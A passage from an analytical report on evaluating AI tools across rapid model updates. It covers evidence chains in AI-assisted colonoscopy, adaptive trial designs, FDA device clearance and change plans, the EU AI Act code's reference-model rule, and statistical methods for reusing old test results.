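Other studies have found much the same. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describe an Italian trial with more than 1,000 people in which AI increased detection of adenomas overall but not of advanced adenomas. In a trial of 1,356 people, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found significant gains only in an exploratory subgroup, mostly in the smallest adenomas. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 procedures in routine practice and reports adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without, but advanced adenomas in 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without.

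The link may be weak rather than absent. Across the pooled trials, Soleymanjahi and colleagues found advanced growths in 12.7% of people examined with AI and 11.5% of those examined without it, a small but statistically significant difference. The number of advanced growths per examination was about the same. AI may therefore help a little where doctors miss more growths, but much less than an 8-point gain in adenoma detection would suggest.

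Another downside of the extra findings is that doctors remove more harmless polyps. In an analysis summarised by the American College of Physicians (2023), they removed 0.52 per colonoscopy with AI and 0.34 without it.

### From polyps to cancer

None of these trials followed people long enough to count cancers, so *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to complete the evidence chain. The simulation combined detection rates from trials with observational data on how detection relates to cancer, and covered ten years for groups of 100,000 people. With colonoscopy as the first screening test, 824 people developed cancer without AI and 713 with it, though the interval around that difference includes zero. The number of people having follow-up colonoscopies rose much more clearly, from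 26,453 to 32,819, or about 57 extra people for each cancer avoided.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes an American simulation that projected 7,194 fewer cancers nationwide and a saving of $57 for each person screened. Those results depend heavily on an untested link, the assumption that gains in detection would last through repeated rounds of screening and would prevent cancer. The simulation calculates what follows from that assumption but provides no evidence that it is true.

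Three guideline panels on computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy used the same review of trials but reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation (The Hospitalist, 2025). The BMJ's panel made a weak recommendation against routine use (*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, 2025). A European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, 2025).

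The European panel rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, low for the adenoma detection rate, and very low for the number of cancers, which comes later in the chain. Because the evidence was so uncertain, the choice depended mainly on how panel members weighed a small possible reduction in cancer against more follow-up examinations. According to Puig and Pellisé, a large study called ACCEPT should help to show whether better detection prevents cancer.

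### Retesting only the links that changed

A trial of a whole product tests everything at once, so after an update it is hard to know how much of the result still applies. With an evidence chain, people can work out which links the update could have affected and test only those.

In colonoscopy, the link from software to detection seems the most likely to need new evidence when the software changes. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and estimated that one product, ENDO-AID, raised the adenoma detection rate by 26% and another, GI Genius, raised it by 15%. The intervals overlap, so the products may not differ, but assuming that they perform equally would be unwise. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, pooled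 results separately for each system. By contrast, the chance that an adenoma of a given type and size will become cancer doesn't depend on the software that found it, so evidence on that link can remain valid across many software versions.

For the lesson planner, the tests would depend on the update:

| Change to the product | What the school should test again |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Quality of the plans, and time spent correcting them |
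| A new interface or tighter usage limits | Whether teachers still use it |
| Plans in a very different teaching style | Quality of the plans, and whether they still lead to better lessons |
| A chatbot for pupils | A new chain, because pupils now use the AI themselves |

Department heads could rate 100 plans from a new model in about a week, which is fast enough to keep up with new models. A trial of pupils' learning would be too slow.

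Retesting one link saves work only if the later links still apply to what the new version produces. Suppose an update to the colonoscopy software raises the adenoma detection rate by another 3 points, all of it from growths under 5 millimetres. The retested link will look stronger, but the average adenoma found will be less dangerous, so the old figure for cancers prevented per adenoma will be too high. Whoever runs the new test should therefore record what kinds of adenoma the software finds as well as how many. For the lesson planner, department heads should score the new plans and also check whether they differ in kind from the old ones.

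In medicine, the Task Force can extend evidence from one preventive service to a newer one, but Krist and colleagues say this is uncommon and depends heavily on how closely the two are related.

### Pathways that nobody drew

A trial that counts deaths will include deaths from causes its designers never considered, but an evidence chain covers only the pathways its author thought of. If the author leaves out a harm, they won't look for evidence of it, and the chain will still appear complete.

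The colonoscopy chain ran from software to polyps to cancer, and left out how the software might affect the doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some examinations. The adenoma detection rate in their examinations without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. If doctors lose skill this way, patients could be worse off whenever the software is unavailable. The loss could also make AI look better in trials by lowering the performance of doctors in the comparison group.

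Zhou points out that the study was observational and did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The number of advanced adenomas found also stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Anyone who discounts AI's gains because they are mostly in minor adenomas should discount this loss for the same reason.

A later Norwegian study did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that chance could explain. But the comparison did not adjust for differences between patients, and its interval is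 wide enough to allow a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also used different software and counted different things, so the question is still open. A hospital that uses AI could check its own doctors by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations and tracking what they find.

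## Trial designs that can absorb model updates

Retesting one link in an evidence chain can take a week, but it usually still takes a trial to find out whether pupils learn more or patients stay healthier. Researchers can try to finish the trial sooner, and can also design it to allow model updates partway through.

### Where the time goes

Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a randomized trial takes one to two years, which is low compared with other figures. *Assessment of Health Information Technology Interventions in Evidence-Based Medicine* covers 51 trials of health technology and reports an average of nearly three years from registration to publication. For efficacy trials in general, *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* gives about five and a half years from first enrolment to publication, and seven or more from the grant application.

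A developer can avoid more of this at some stages than at others. The table compares a hypothetical 18-month trial of an AI tutor with the same trial conducted inside a product that already has many users.

| Stage | Conventional trial | Inside a popular product |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and set-up | 4 months | 1 month, with a standing protocol that covers later versions |
| Recruitment | 7 months | Under a week |
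| Follow-up to a test | 3 months | 3 months |
| Analysis and publication | 4 months | 2 weeks, as a preprint |

Recruitment shrinks most. Suppose that half of pupils pass the test without the tutor, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 60%. It uses the two-sided 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of pupils needed in each group is

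n = (1.96√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842√(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 388

Here 0.55 is the average of the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. If 20,000 eligible pupils open the app each day and 2% agree to take part, the developer can recruit all 776 pupils in two days. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take about 1,565 pupils per group, which adds less than a week to recruitment. But if pupils sit the test after three months, the result takes at least that long, however many pupils use the app.

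Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Google run tens of thousands of randomized experiments a year by giving different users different versions of a product, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*. The developer of an AI tutor could do the same and get an answer in days by counting the practice problems pupils solve in the app, but that count would be a poor surrogate outcome for learning.

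With the real test, the fast trial still takes nearly five months, long enough for Anthropic to have replaced Opus 4.6 twice. Speed helps, but the trial also needs a way to deal with new versions. Four designs offer one:

| Design | What researchers randomize | What may change | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker trial | Patients, between standard treatment and new versions their doctor would use | Versions join and leave, with no fixed end date | Each version against standard treatment, using data on similar versions |
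| Trial of a principle | People, between the product and a comparison | Anything outside a written principle | The principle, averaged over the versions used |
| Platform trial | People, among several versions and a shared comparison group | Versions join and leave under one protocol | Each version against the comparison group |
| Rollout in random order | Clinics or schools, to a starting date | The number of sites with the product | Sites that have it against sites still waiting |

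### Tracker trials

*Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) describes a similar problem with devices for repairing aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. The health economist Martin Buxton summarized the problem as "It's always too early to start a trial, until it is too late." Manufacturers were changing the devices almost monthly, but if researchers waited for a settled design before starting a trial, many surgeons would by then have made up their minds and refused to randomize patients.

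A tracker trial starts early and keeps going. In the worked example, each surgeon randomizes patients between the options that surgeon considers reasonable, initially open surgery or one of the new devices. Researchers analyse the results every quarter, drop devices that do badly and add new ones. If the devices turn out better than open surgery, the trial then compares the leading devices with each other.

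Few patients have received a new device, so the analysis also uses data from similar devices, based on what Lilford and colleagues call "family resemblances". In their example, combined data from several devices that share one material show poor results after a couple of years, and doctors recall the patients who received that material. Several AI tutors built on the same model could also be analysed together. I'd trust this less for AI, because two successive models can share a name and a developer and still behave differently for reasons nobody can list. If the new model is bad, data from its good predecessors will make it look better than it is.

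Frequent analysis also creates false alarms. If researchers test a useless product at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of patients, they have about a 19% chance of declaring a difference at some point. Stricter thresholds at each look can fix this. Lilford and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief as data arrive, and suggest showing interim results to doctors and patients. They cite one trial where this did not harm recruitment, but also a study that found lower recruitment in trials that shared interim results.

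Few trials have adopted the idea. The IDEAL Collaboration, which sets out methods for evaluating surgery, lists tracker trials among its options. But *Characterization of medical device randomized controlled trials with adaptive designs* found only 105 adaptive randomized trials among 49,721 device trials registered from 2000 to 2024. Half of the 105 used a design that lets researchers stop the trial early, which doesn't accommodate a new version of the device.

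### Trials of a principle

Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) argue in *Trials of Intervention Principles* that health apps change too often for a trial of one frozen version to be much use. Freezing an app also preserves any faults the trial uncovers. They propose testing the principle behind the app instead. Before the trial, researchers write a statement of the strategy, the features that deliver it and the intended result. They may then change anything the statement doesn't mention.

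Their example is MyFitnessPal, an app that helps people lose weight through goals, self-monitoring and feedback. Adding a barcode scanner for recording food would be acceptable, since it only makes monitoring easier. Adding a social network probably wouldn't be acceptable, because it could motivate people through peer pressure, and nobody could then tell whether the goals and feedback had worked.

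For an AI tutor, the principle might be that giving hints without full answers improves pupils' scores when they later work alone. The design would allow a new underlying model, but that model might give away answers more readily than the old one, even with the same instructions. The trial would then no longer be testing its principle, so researchers would need to read a sample of conversations after every update to check for this. Mohr and colleagues expected most changes to be minor and infrequent, but replacing the whole model is a major change.

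The proposal offers some protection against researchers making changes until they get the result they want. Researchers record in advance how much use they expect each feature to get, and they can monitor how people use the app while the comparison group's results stay hidden. If two fixes look promising, they can randomize users between them and pick a winner at a very lenient threshold (a p-value below 0.50). This is enough for choosing a fix during the trial, but Mohr and colleagues warn against generalizing from the result.

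Mohr and colleagues also suggest running a series of small trials, one for each version, and analyzing them jointly at the end. In simplified form, their illustrative model gives the effect on one user as β × v × u, where β is the effect of the best possible version on someone who uses it fully, v is how close the current version comes to that, and u adjusts for incomplete use. Both v and u lie between 0 and 1, so if β is positive, the model cannot represent a version that harms people. They say the model needs refining. For AI, the most important change would be to let each version have its own effect, including a negative one.

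### Platform trials

A platform trial tests several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them while it runs. Britain's RECOVERY trial of covid treatments began recruiting nine days after its researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. It randomized hospital patients to usual care or one of four drugs. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients joined at 176 hospitals between 19 March and 8 June 2020. The comparison of the steroid dexamethasone with usual care included 6,425 of them.

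RECOVERY announced that result on 16 June, before its most recent patients had completed follow-up for the main outcome, death within 28 days. It took about 14 weeks to go from submitting a protocol to announcing that a drug saved lives.

The trial then carried on with other drugs. By the time of *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, it had stopped three of the original treatments and was testing four others. A later report, *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, lists ten treatments with published results. Six covid platform trials together added about 50 treatment arms and stopped more than half, according to *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*.

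Model versions could take the place of drugs in a platform trial. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* for software that predicts risks such as sepsis. They think language models need further methods, partly because the same question can produce different answers. Trials already average over different patients and doctors, so this variation needn't rule one out, but researchers would have to record the model's full version and settings. *The RADx Tech Clinical Studies Core* describes a precedent outside drugs, an American programme's platform for covid tests in which devices could join when they were ready and leave when they had finished or failed.

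With 388 pupils per group, testing three tutor versions in separate trials requires 2,328 pupils, while testing them in one trial with a shared comparison group requires 1,552. This saving assumes all three versions are available at once. If the third version arrives in June, its pupils should be compared only with comparison pupils randomized from June onwards, because the time of year and the AI tools pupils use elsewhere may have changed since February.

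Model retirement is a harder problem. If a version is current for six weeks, a trial can easily recruit 388 pupils in that time, but each pupil will need the version for the full three months before the test. Unless the developer keeps the old version running, pupils will finish the trial on a different model from the one they were assigned. In drug trials, the manufacturer seldom withdraws the drug halfway through a patient's course.

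### Rollouts in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, groups of sites switch to a new product one after another in random order. Managers often want everyone to have the product, but they may still agree to this design because chance decides only who gets it first. Raldow, Raja and colleagues used it in 48 clinics at UCLA Health, where an AI model identified patients at risk of preventable emergency visits and hospital admissions so that staff could offer them extra care.

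*Pragmatic Integration of User-Centered Design and Implementation Science* describes a staggered rollout of a prompt about naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The researchers chose this design because hospital leaders wanted the prompt in all their outpatient clinics, which ruled out ordinary randomization.

Frequent model updates weaken this design badly. Suppose four groups of clinics start at different times, and the developer releases a new version in each period:

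| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | None | None | B | C | D |
| 3 | None | None | None | C | D |
| 4 | None | None | None | None | D |

Only one group of clinics uses version A. By the time version D arrives, every clinic has the product, so the trial can't show whether D is better than no product, even though D is the version the clinics will keep using. The hospital could avoid this by having one group wait another period for the product, or by freezing the version until the rollout ends.

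Randomizing whole classes or sites also takes more people. If classes have 25 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, a simple trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many pupils. The 388 pupils needed per group become about 1,320, or 53 classes.

### Trials built into ordinary use

Two recent medical approaches go further and treat deployment itself as the trial. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) describes one, called dynamic deployment. The intervention is the whole system, including the models, the people using them, the interface and the process for making updates. A hospital could retrain the model or switch to another company's during the trial, and would judge the system by outcomes such as 30-day readmissions.

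Rosenthal and colleagues compare dynamic deployment to some early drug trials that already use incoming results to decide what the next patient should receive. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the drug in those trials stays the same, whereas in dynamic deployment the treatment itself changes. They would also allow dynamic deployment without a comparison group, which would make it monitoring rather than a trial.

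Constant feedback can also steer a system in the wrong direction. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A hospital that used the judge's scores both to choose updates and to evaluate them would have recorded an improvement. The paper recommends comparing each changed system with the one it would replace, on cases the developers have never used.

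Fosset and colleagues give an example of a more controlled update. A sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over, so the hospital switches off the model's alerts for that group. Engineers recalibrate the model, then run it for seven days without showing doctors its output. If it passes, the hospital turns the alerts back on. The rules for pausing the model and the limits on what engineers may change are written before the trial starts.

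The other approach is to make a short randomized deployment the default whenever a hospital introduces an AI tool. The hospital gives the tool to a random half of its doctors, compares the two groups for some weeks and decides whether to extend it to the rest. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* presents a randomized trial of software that drafts doctors' notes as a model for evaluating other AI tools. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was short and took place at one medical centre, and they leave effects on the quality and cost of care to longer studies.

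Randomizing a rollout that was already planned may be the most practical of these ideas, because it requires little extra from the hospital. One health system had planned to turn on a revised heart failure prompt for all its virtual cardiology visits, but instead randomized half of the clinics to the new prompt and left the others on the existing one. A short trial also has a good chance of finishing before the next update. Its main weakness is that it can detect only effects that appear within weeks.

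### What an average over versions can hide

If a model changes mid-trial and researchers analyse all participants together, they estimate an average effect across the versions. Suppose a trial randomizes 2,400 pupils, half of them to an AI tutor. The developer updates the tutor twice, so the trial tests three versions, each with 400 pupils using it and 400 in the comparison group over the same period. In every period, half of the comparison pupils pass.

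| Tutor version | Pass rate with tutor | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | +12 | +5 to +19 |
| B | 62% | +12 | +5 to +19 |
| C | 44% | −6 | −13 to +1 |
| All three together | 56% | +6 | +2 to +10 |

The trial has found a statistically significant benefit, yet version C, the one now on sale, probably makes pupils do worse. Testing C alone for statistical significance would also miss the problem, because its interval just includes zero. Comparing the versions reveals it, since C's effect is 18 points below that of A and B, a gap of more than four standard errors. Researchers who allow updates should report each version separately, test whether the effect changed, and recruit enough people for each version, which here means about 388 per group every time the model changes.

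The average also depends on the release schedule. If version C had been in use for half the trial instead of a third, the overall benefit would have been 3 points instead of 6, even though no version performed any differently.

The combined figure estimates the effect, over the months of the trial, of a policy of using whatever model is current. The estimate is relevant to a school that follows this policy by accepting every update automatically. But using it to predict next year's benefit assumes that future updates will resemble past ones, and two updates are very little evidence for that.

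Fosset and colleagues suggest estimating what would have happened if the first version had stayed in place. This requires a statistical model because nobody was using the first version after the switch. A developer that can still run the old version could do better by keeping a random half of the participants on it for a few weeks after the update, which would make the update a small randomized trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model is a replaceable component, and comparing the old and new versions this way would measure the effect of each replacement.

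### Which claims these trials can test

All of these designs work best for outcomes that are common and appear quickly, such as a doctor's diagnostic accuracy, the time spent writing notes or a pupil's score on next week's test. If an update makes one of these worse, the trial can detect it within weeks, and the hospital or school can go back to the old version.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. A trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000 with the same power as before. A company with hundreds of millions of users could enrol that many, but it would also have to find out who had been harmed, and much of the harm might happen where its software can't record it.

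A delayed harm may not be traceable to a single model version. A clinician who always used the newest Claude Opus model from February to September 2026 would have used five. If that clinician had become worse at diagnosis without AI by the end of the year, a trial could attribute the decline to the policy of using current models, but probably not to any one model.

Serious irreversible harms raise an ethical problem that better statistics can't solve. The RECOVERY trial had to give covid patients hydroxychloroquine to find out that it didn't help them and may have harmed them. That was defensible because doctors were already using the drug widely, nobody knew whether it worked, and the patients had consented. If a developer gave a random half of its users a model that might help people make weapons, the likely victims would not have consented. The developer would also learn little about the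 few users who wanted to cause harm, and could stop the trial only after they had succeeded. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves doubt that continual learning is worth the risk in surgical robots or in systems that act without a human in the loop.

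## Carrying evidence from one model version to the next

Even a trial that allows updates eventually ends, and the developer then releases another version. Bridging means using evidence about an earlier version, plus limited new tests, to support a claim about a later one. Developers compare the new version with an already assessed model, called the reference model. Regulators have long accepted similar comparisons for medical devices, and the European Union now accepts them for the most advanced AI models.

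### Clearance by equivalence to an earlier device

Most medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate, as the National Academies explain. More than 3,000 devices a year take this route, according to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals. The maker doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe and effective, so any mistake in assessing the predicate can carry over to the new device.

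Predicates usually have predicates of their own. Emerging Health (2021) traced the predicates of 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. The makers of these devices cited over 1,800 predicates, and the makers of those predicates had cited over 6,100.

Two 2023 studies in the medical journal JAMA examined whether devices are more likely to have problems when their predicates did. One looked at 127 devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. According to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*, 44.1% of them had a predicate with a Class I recall. MedTech Dive reports that devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall.

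The other study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% of them later had a serious or moderate recall. The probability of recall was 1.25 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the number of predicates (95% interval 0.62 to 1.87), and 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the age of the newest predicate.

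These are correlations, not measurements of how far devices drift from their ancestors. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, so a device and its predicate may both have recalls because of what they do, not because the device inherited a flaw from its predicate. Complicated devices may also need more predicates. The FDA's own study, *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, says that the agency's computer systems could not reliably count predicates, that three devices heavily influenced the average rate of problem reports, and that most reports lacked the details needed to identify the clearance.

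The finding about age may be the most relevant to AI. One plausible explanation is that an older predicate's faults have had more time to emerge. AI reference models seldom have that time. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it compared the model mainly with Mythos 5, which was 45 days old and had been suspended for part of that time.

In 2023 the FDA drafted advice on choosing predicates. It recommended devices that were cleared using well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. But the FDA left the legal standard for equivalence unchanged.

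### Change plans approved in advance

The FDA also lets makers of AI devices get approval for future changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

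Suppose a company sells software that warns hospitals about sepsis and wants to retrain it every three months. In its plan, the company could commit to releasing a retrained version only if it catches at least 85% of sepsis cases in a fixed set of patient records and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of the other records. The FDA can judge whether this is a good test before anyone knows which versions will pass. Under 510(k), by contrast, the company chooses a predicate after building the new device, when it already knows which comparison looks best.

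A fixed pass mark also limits drift, because the tenth version has to catch 85% of cases just as the first did. However, if engineers tune every version against the same records, the software may do well on those records and worse on new patients, so the company should regularly replace some of the records.

Change plans are harder to write for a product built on someone else's language model. A company that uses Claude in a diagnostic assistant could list "switch to the next Claude model" as a planned change, but it couldn't describe how that model will differ or what new mistakes it will make. Its assessment of the likely effects would therefore be mostly guesswork. It could still commit to a broad set of tests, which would be better than choosing tests after seeing the new model.

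### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on a small number of developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the law calls systemic risk. These developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, still uses the code's original numbering. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

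The code allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers have to make the comparison separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report.
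- The developer knows enough about how it works and behaves. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
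- It has no known differences, for example in its behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

A developer that shows all this doesn't have to let outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to update the report every six months.

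Reusing evidence from an earlier version can save a lot of time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is four of the six weeks between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The developer still has to assess the model itself, send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison, and report serious incidents.

The benchmark condition works best for risks that come from capability. A model that knows less virology is usually less useful to someone making a biological weapon. But a less capable model may still have weaker safeguards or be more prone to deceive its users. The third condition is meant to catch such differences, but it covers only those that are known, and a developer that has skipped outside testing will probably know of fewer.

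Two models can also get equal scores when one is more capable, for example if both score 100%. Anthropic had this problem with a set of AI research tasks that it once used to rule out dangerous abilities. The company stopped relying on them because Opus 5 passed the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks.

The code doesn't make clear whether chains can form, with each model judged against the one before it. If a developer skips outside evaluation because a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, the new model arguably hasn't had a full assessment, so it couldn't serve as the reference for the next. That reading would stop the drift that 510(k) permits. But the developer could reply that its own assessment was complete and that outside evaluation is a separate duty. The AI Office could settle this by announcing which reading it accepts.

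If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the assessment work it skipped. In the six months after Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic released three more Opus models. A developer could therefore replace a doubtful model before the deadline without completing that model's assessment. A shorter deadline would make sense for the most serious risks.

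Outsiders will struggle to check these comparisons, since the developer may not have to publish even a summary. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

### How much should an old result count?

None of these rules gives a formula for combining old and new test results. Statisticians sometimes use a power prior, which counts each old observation as a fraction *a* of a new one. The old data are ignored if *a* is 0 and count as much as new data if *a* is 1.

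Suppose a safeguard failed 3 times in 1,000 tests on the old version and has not failed in 100 tests on the new one. Before seeing any data, the tester treats every failure rate as equally likely (a uniform prior), which has the same effect as adding one failure and one success. The estimated failure rate is then

(1 + 3*a*) / (102 + 1,000*a*)

| Fraction *a* | Old tests, in effect | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper limit |
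|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.53% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.36% | 0.7% |

The results are the same in every row, but the upper limit varies fourfold. If the developer has promised a failure rate below 1%, it can meet that target by choosing any *a* above about 0.4. The choice of *a* therefore needs its own evidence and should be made before the new tests begin.

There are too few new tests to provide that evidence. If the new version failed 2% of the time, nearly seven times as often as the old one, it would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests.

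Better evidence would come from earlier updates. Suppose a developer has run the same tests on many pairs of successive versions, and the failure rate typically changed by about 0.35 percentage points from one to the next. The old estimate of 0.3% has a standard error of about 0.17 points. A rough formula is

*a* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

where *s* is the standard error and *t* is the typical change between versions. This gives 0.17² / (0.17² + 0.35²), or about 0.2.

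With 10,000 old tests instead of 1,000, the standard error would shrink, but *a* would fall to about 0.02. The old data would be worth about 240 tests of the new version instead of about 200. No number of old tests could be worth more than about 245 new ones, because running more of them wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how much the model changed.

The formula also assumes that the next update will resemble past ones, which may not be true if the developer has changed its training method or attackers have found a new technique. The right fraction can also differ between claims. In the mammography example, the saving in radiologists' time carried over to the new software better than the result on false alarms.

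### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer compares each release with the one before and accepts it if the failure rate is no more than 5% higher in relative terms. A safeguard's failure rate could rise from 1% to 1.05% after one release and 1.1025% after two. After ten releases, it could reach 1% × 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63%, which is 63% higher than the original rate even though every release passed.

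This is the worst case, and developers usually try to improve their safeguards. But comparing each release only with the last one can miss small changes that add up over many releases, as it can in uplift trials.

Stricter limits require more tests. To show that a failure rate near 1% has risen by no more than 5% in relative terms, a developer would need roughly 490,000 tests of each version, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level. A 20% limit would require about 31,000 tests of each version, but after ten releases, each within that limit, the failure rate could be more than six times the original.

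As with uplift trials, the developer should keep a fixed baseline alongside the current one, and here should also limit the total change. The developer can save the original version's results on a fixed set of automated tests and use them after retiring the model. Results from trials with people are harder to reuse, because users change too.

### Reusing a past trial

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, propose a way to use only data from an earlier randomized trial to estimate how an updated model would affect patients. They consider software that advises doctors, for example by alerting them when a patient may be developing a dangerous illness. The trial randomly assigns groups of users, such as whole hospitals, to different models or to none.

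The method makes four main assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output for each patient and through its overall performance, which influences how much doctors trust it.
- If two models give the same output for a patient, the better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model gives it. It leaves the patient as they would have been without any model.
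- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. For survival, these are 0 and 1.

For each kind of patient, researchers then look for a model in the trial that gave the same output as the new model would. If that model performed as well as the new one, they can use its result directly. If it performed worse, its result is a lower limit for the new model, and if it performed better, an upper limit. If no model in the trial gave that output, the outcome could be anything between the minimum and the maximum.

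Chen and Oberst test this in a simulation with four equal groups of patients. Group 1 is the most likely to fall ill, but doctors may already be watching such obvious cases, so an alert raises survival by only about 10 percentage points. In the other groups, it raises survival by about 50 points. The table shows the results that follow from their survival formulas, leaving out sampling error:

| Model | Raises alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Range inferred from the trial |
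|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (in the trial) | Nobody | 32.5% | 30.0% | Measured directly |
| First trial model | Group 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | Measured directly |
| Second trial model | Groups 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | Measured directly |
| New model A | Groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model B | Groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

A hospital that chose by accuracy would wrongly pick model B over model A, which saves more lives. The trial data show that A beats every model in the trial, even though nobody has tried A on patients. B's range is much wider than A's because no model in the trial raised alerts for group 1.

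If the trial included at least two models with different levels of performance, researchers can partly check the assumptions by comparing patients for whom both models gave the same output. If these patients did worse with the better-performing model, the second assumption is false. But passing the check doesn't prove that the assumption is true for future models.

Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in each trial, which a platform trial would do anyway. They acknowledge that their ranges are pessimistic, that a single number may not capture a model's performance, and that the method still requires an initial randomized trial.

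The method suits software with a few possible outputs, like an alert or a risk score. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which may word its answer differently every time. If every new wording counts as an output not seen in the trial, the inferred range covers every possible value and is useless. Researchers could group answers, for example by whether they name the correct diagnosis, but they would then have to assume that a hesitant correct answer affects a doctor in the same way as a persuasive one.

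The method also estimates average outcomes, so like the trials themselves it offers little help with rare harms.

### The decision on Claude Opus 5

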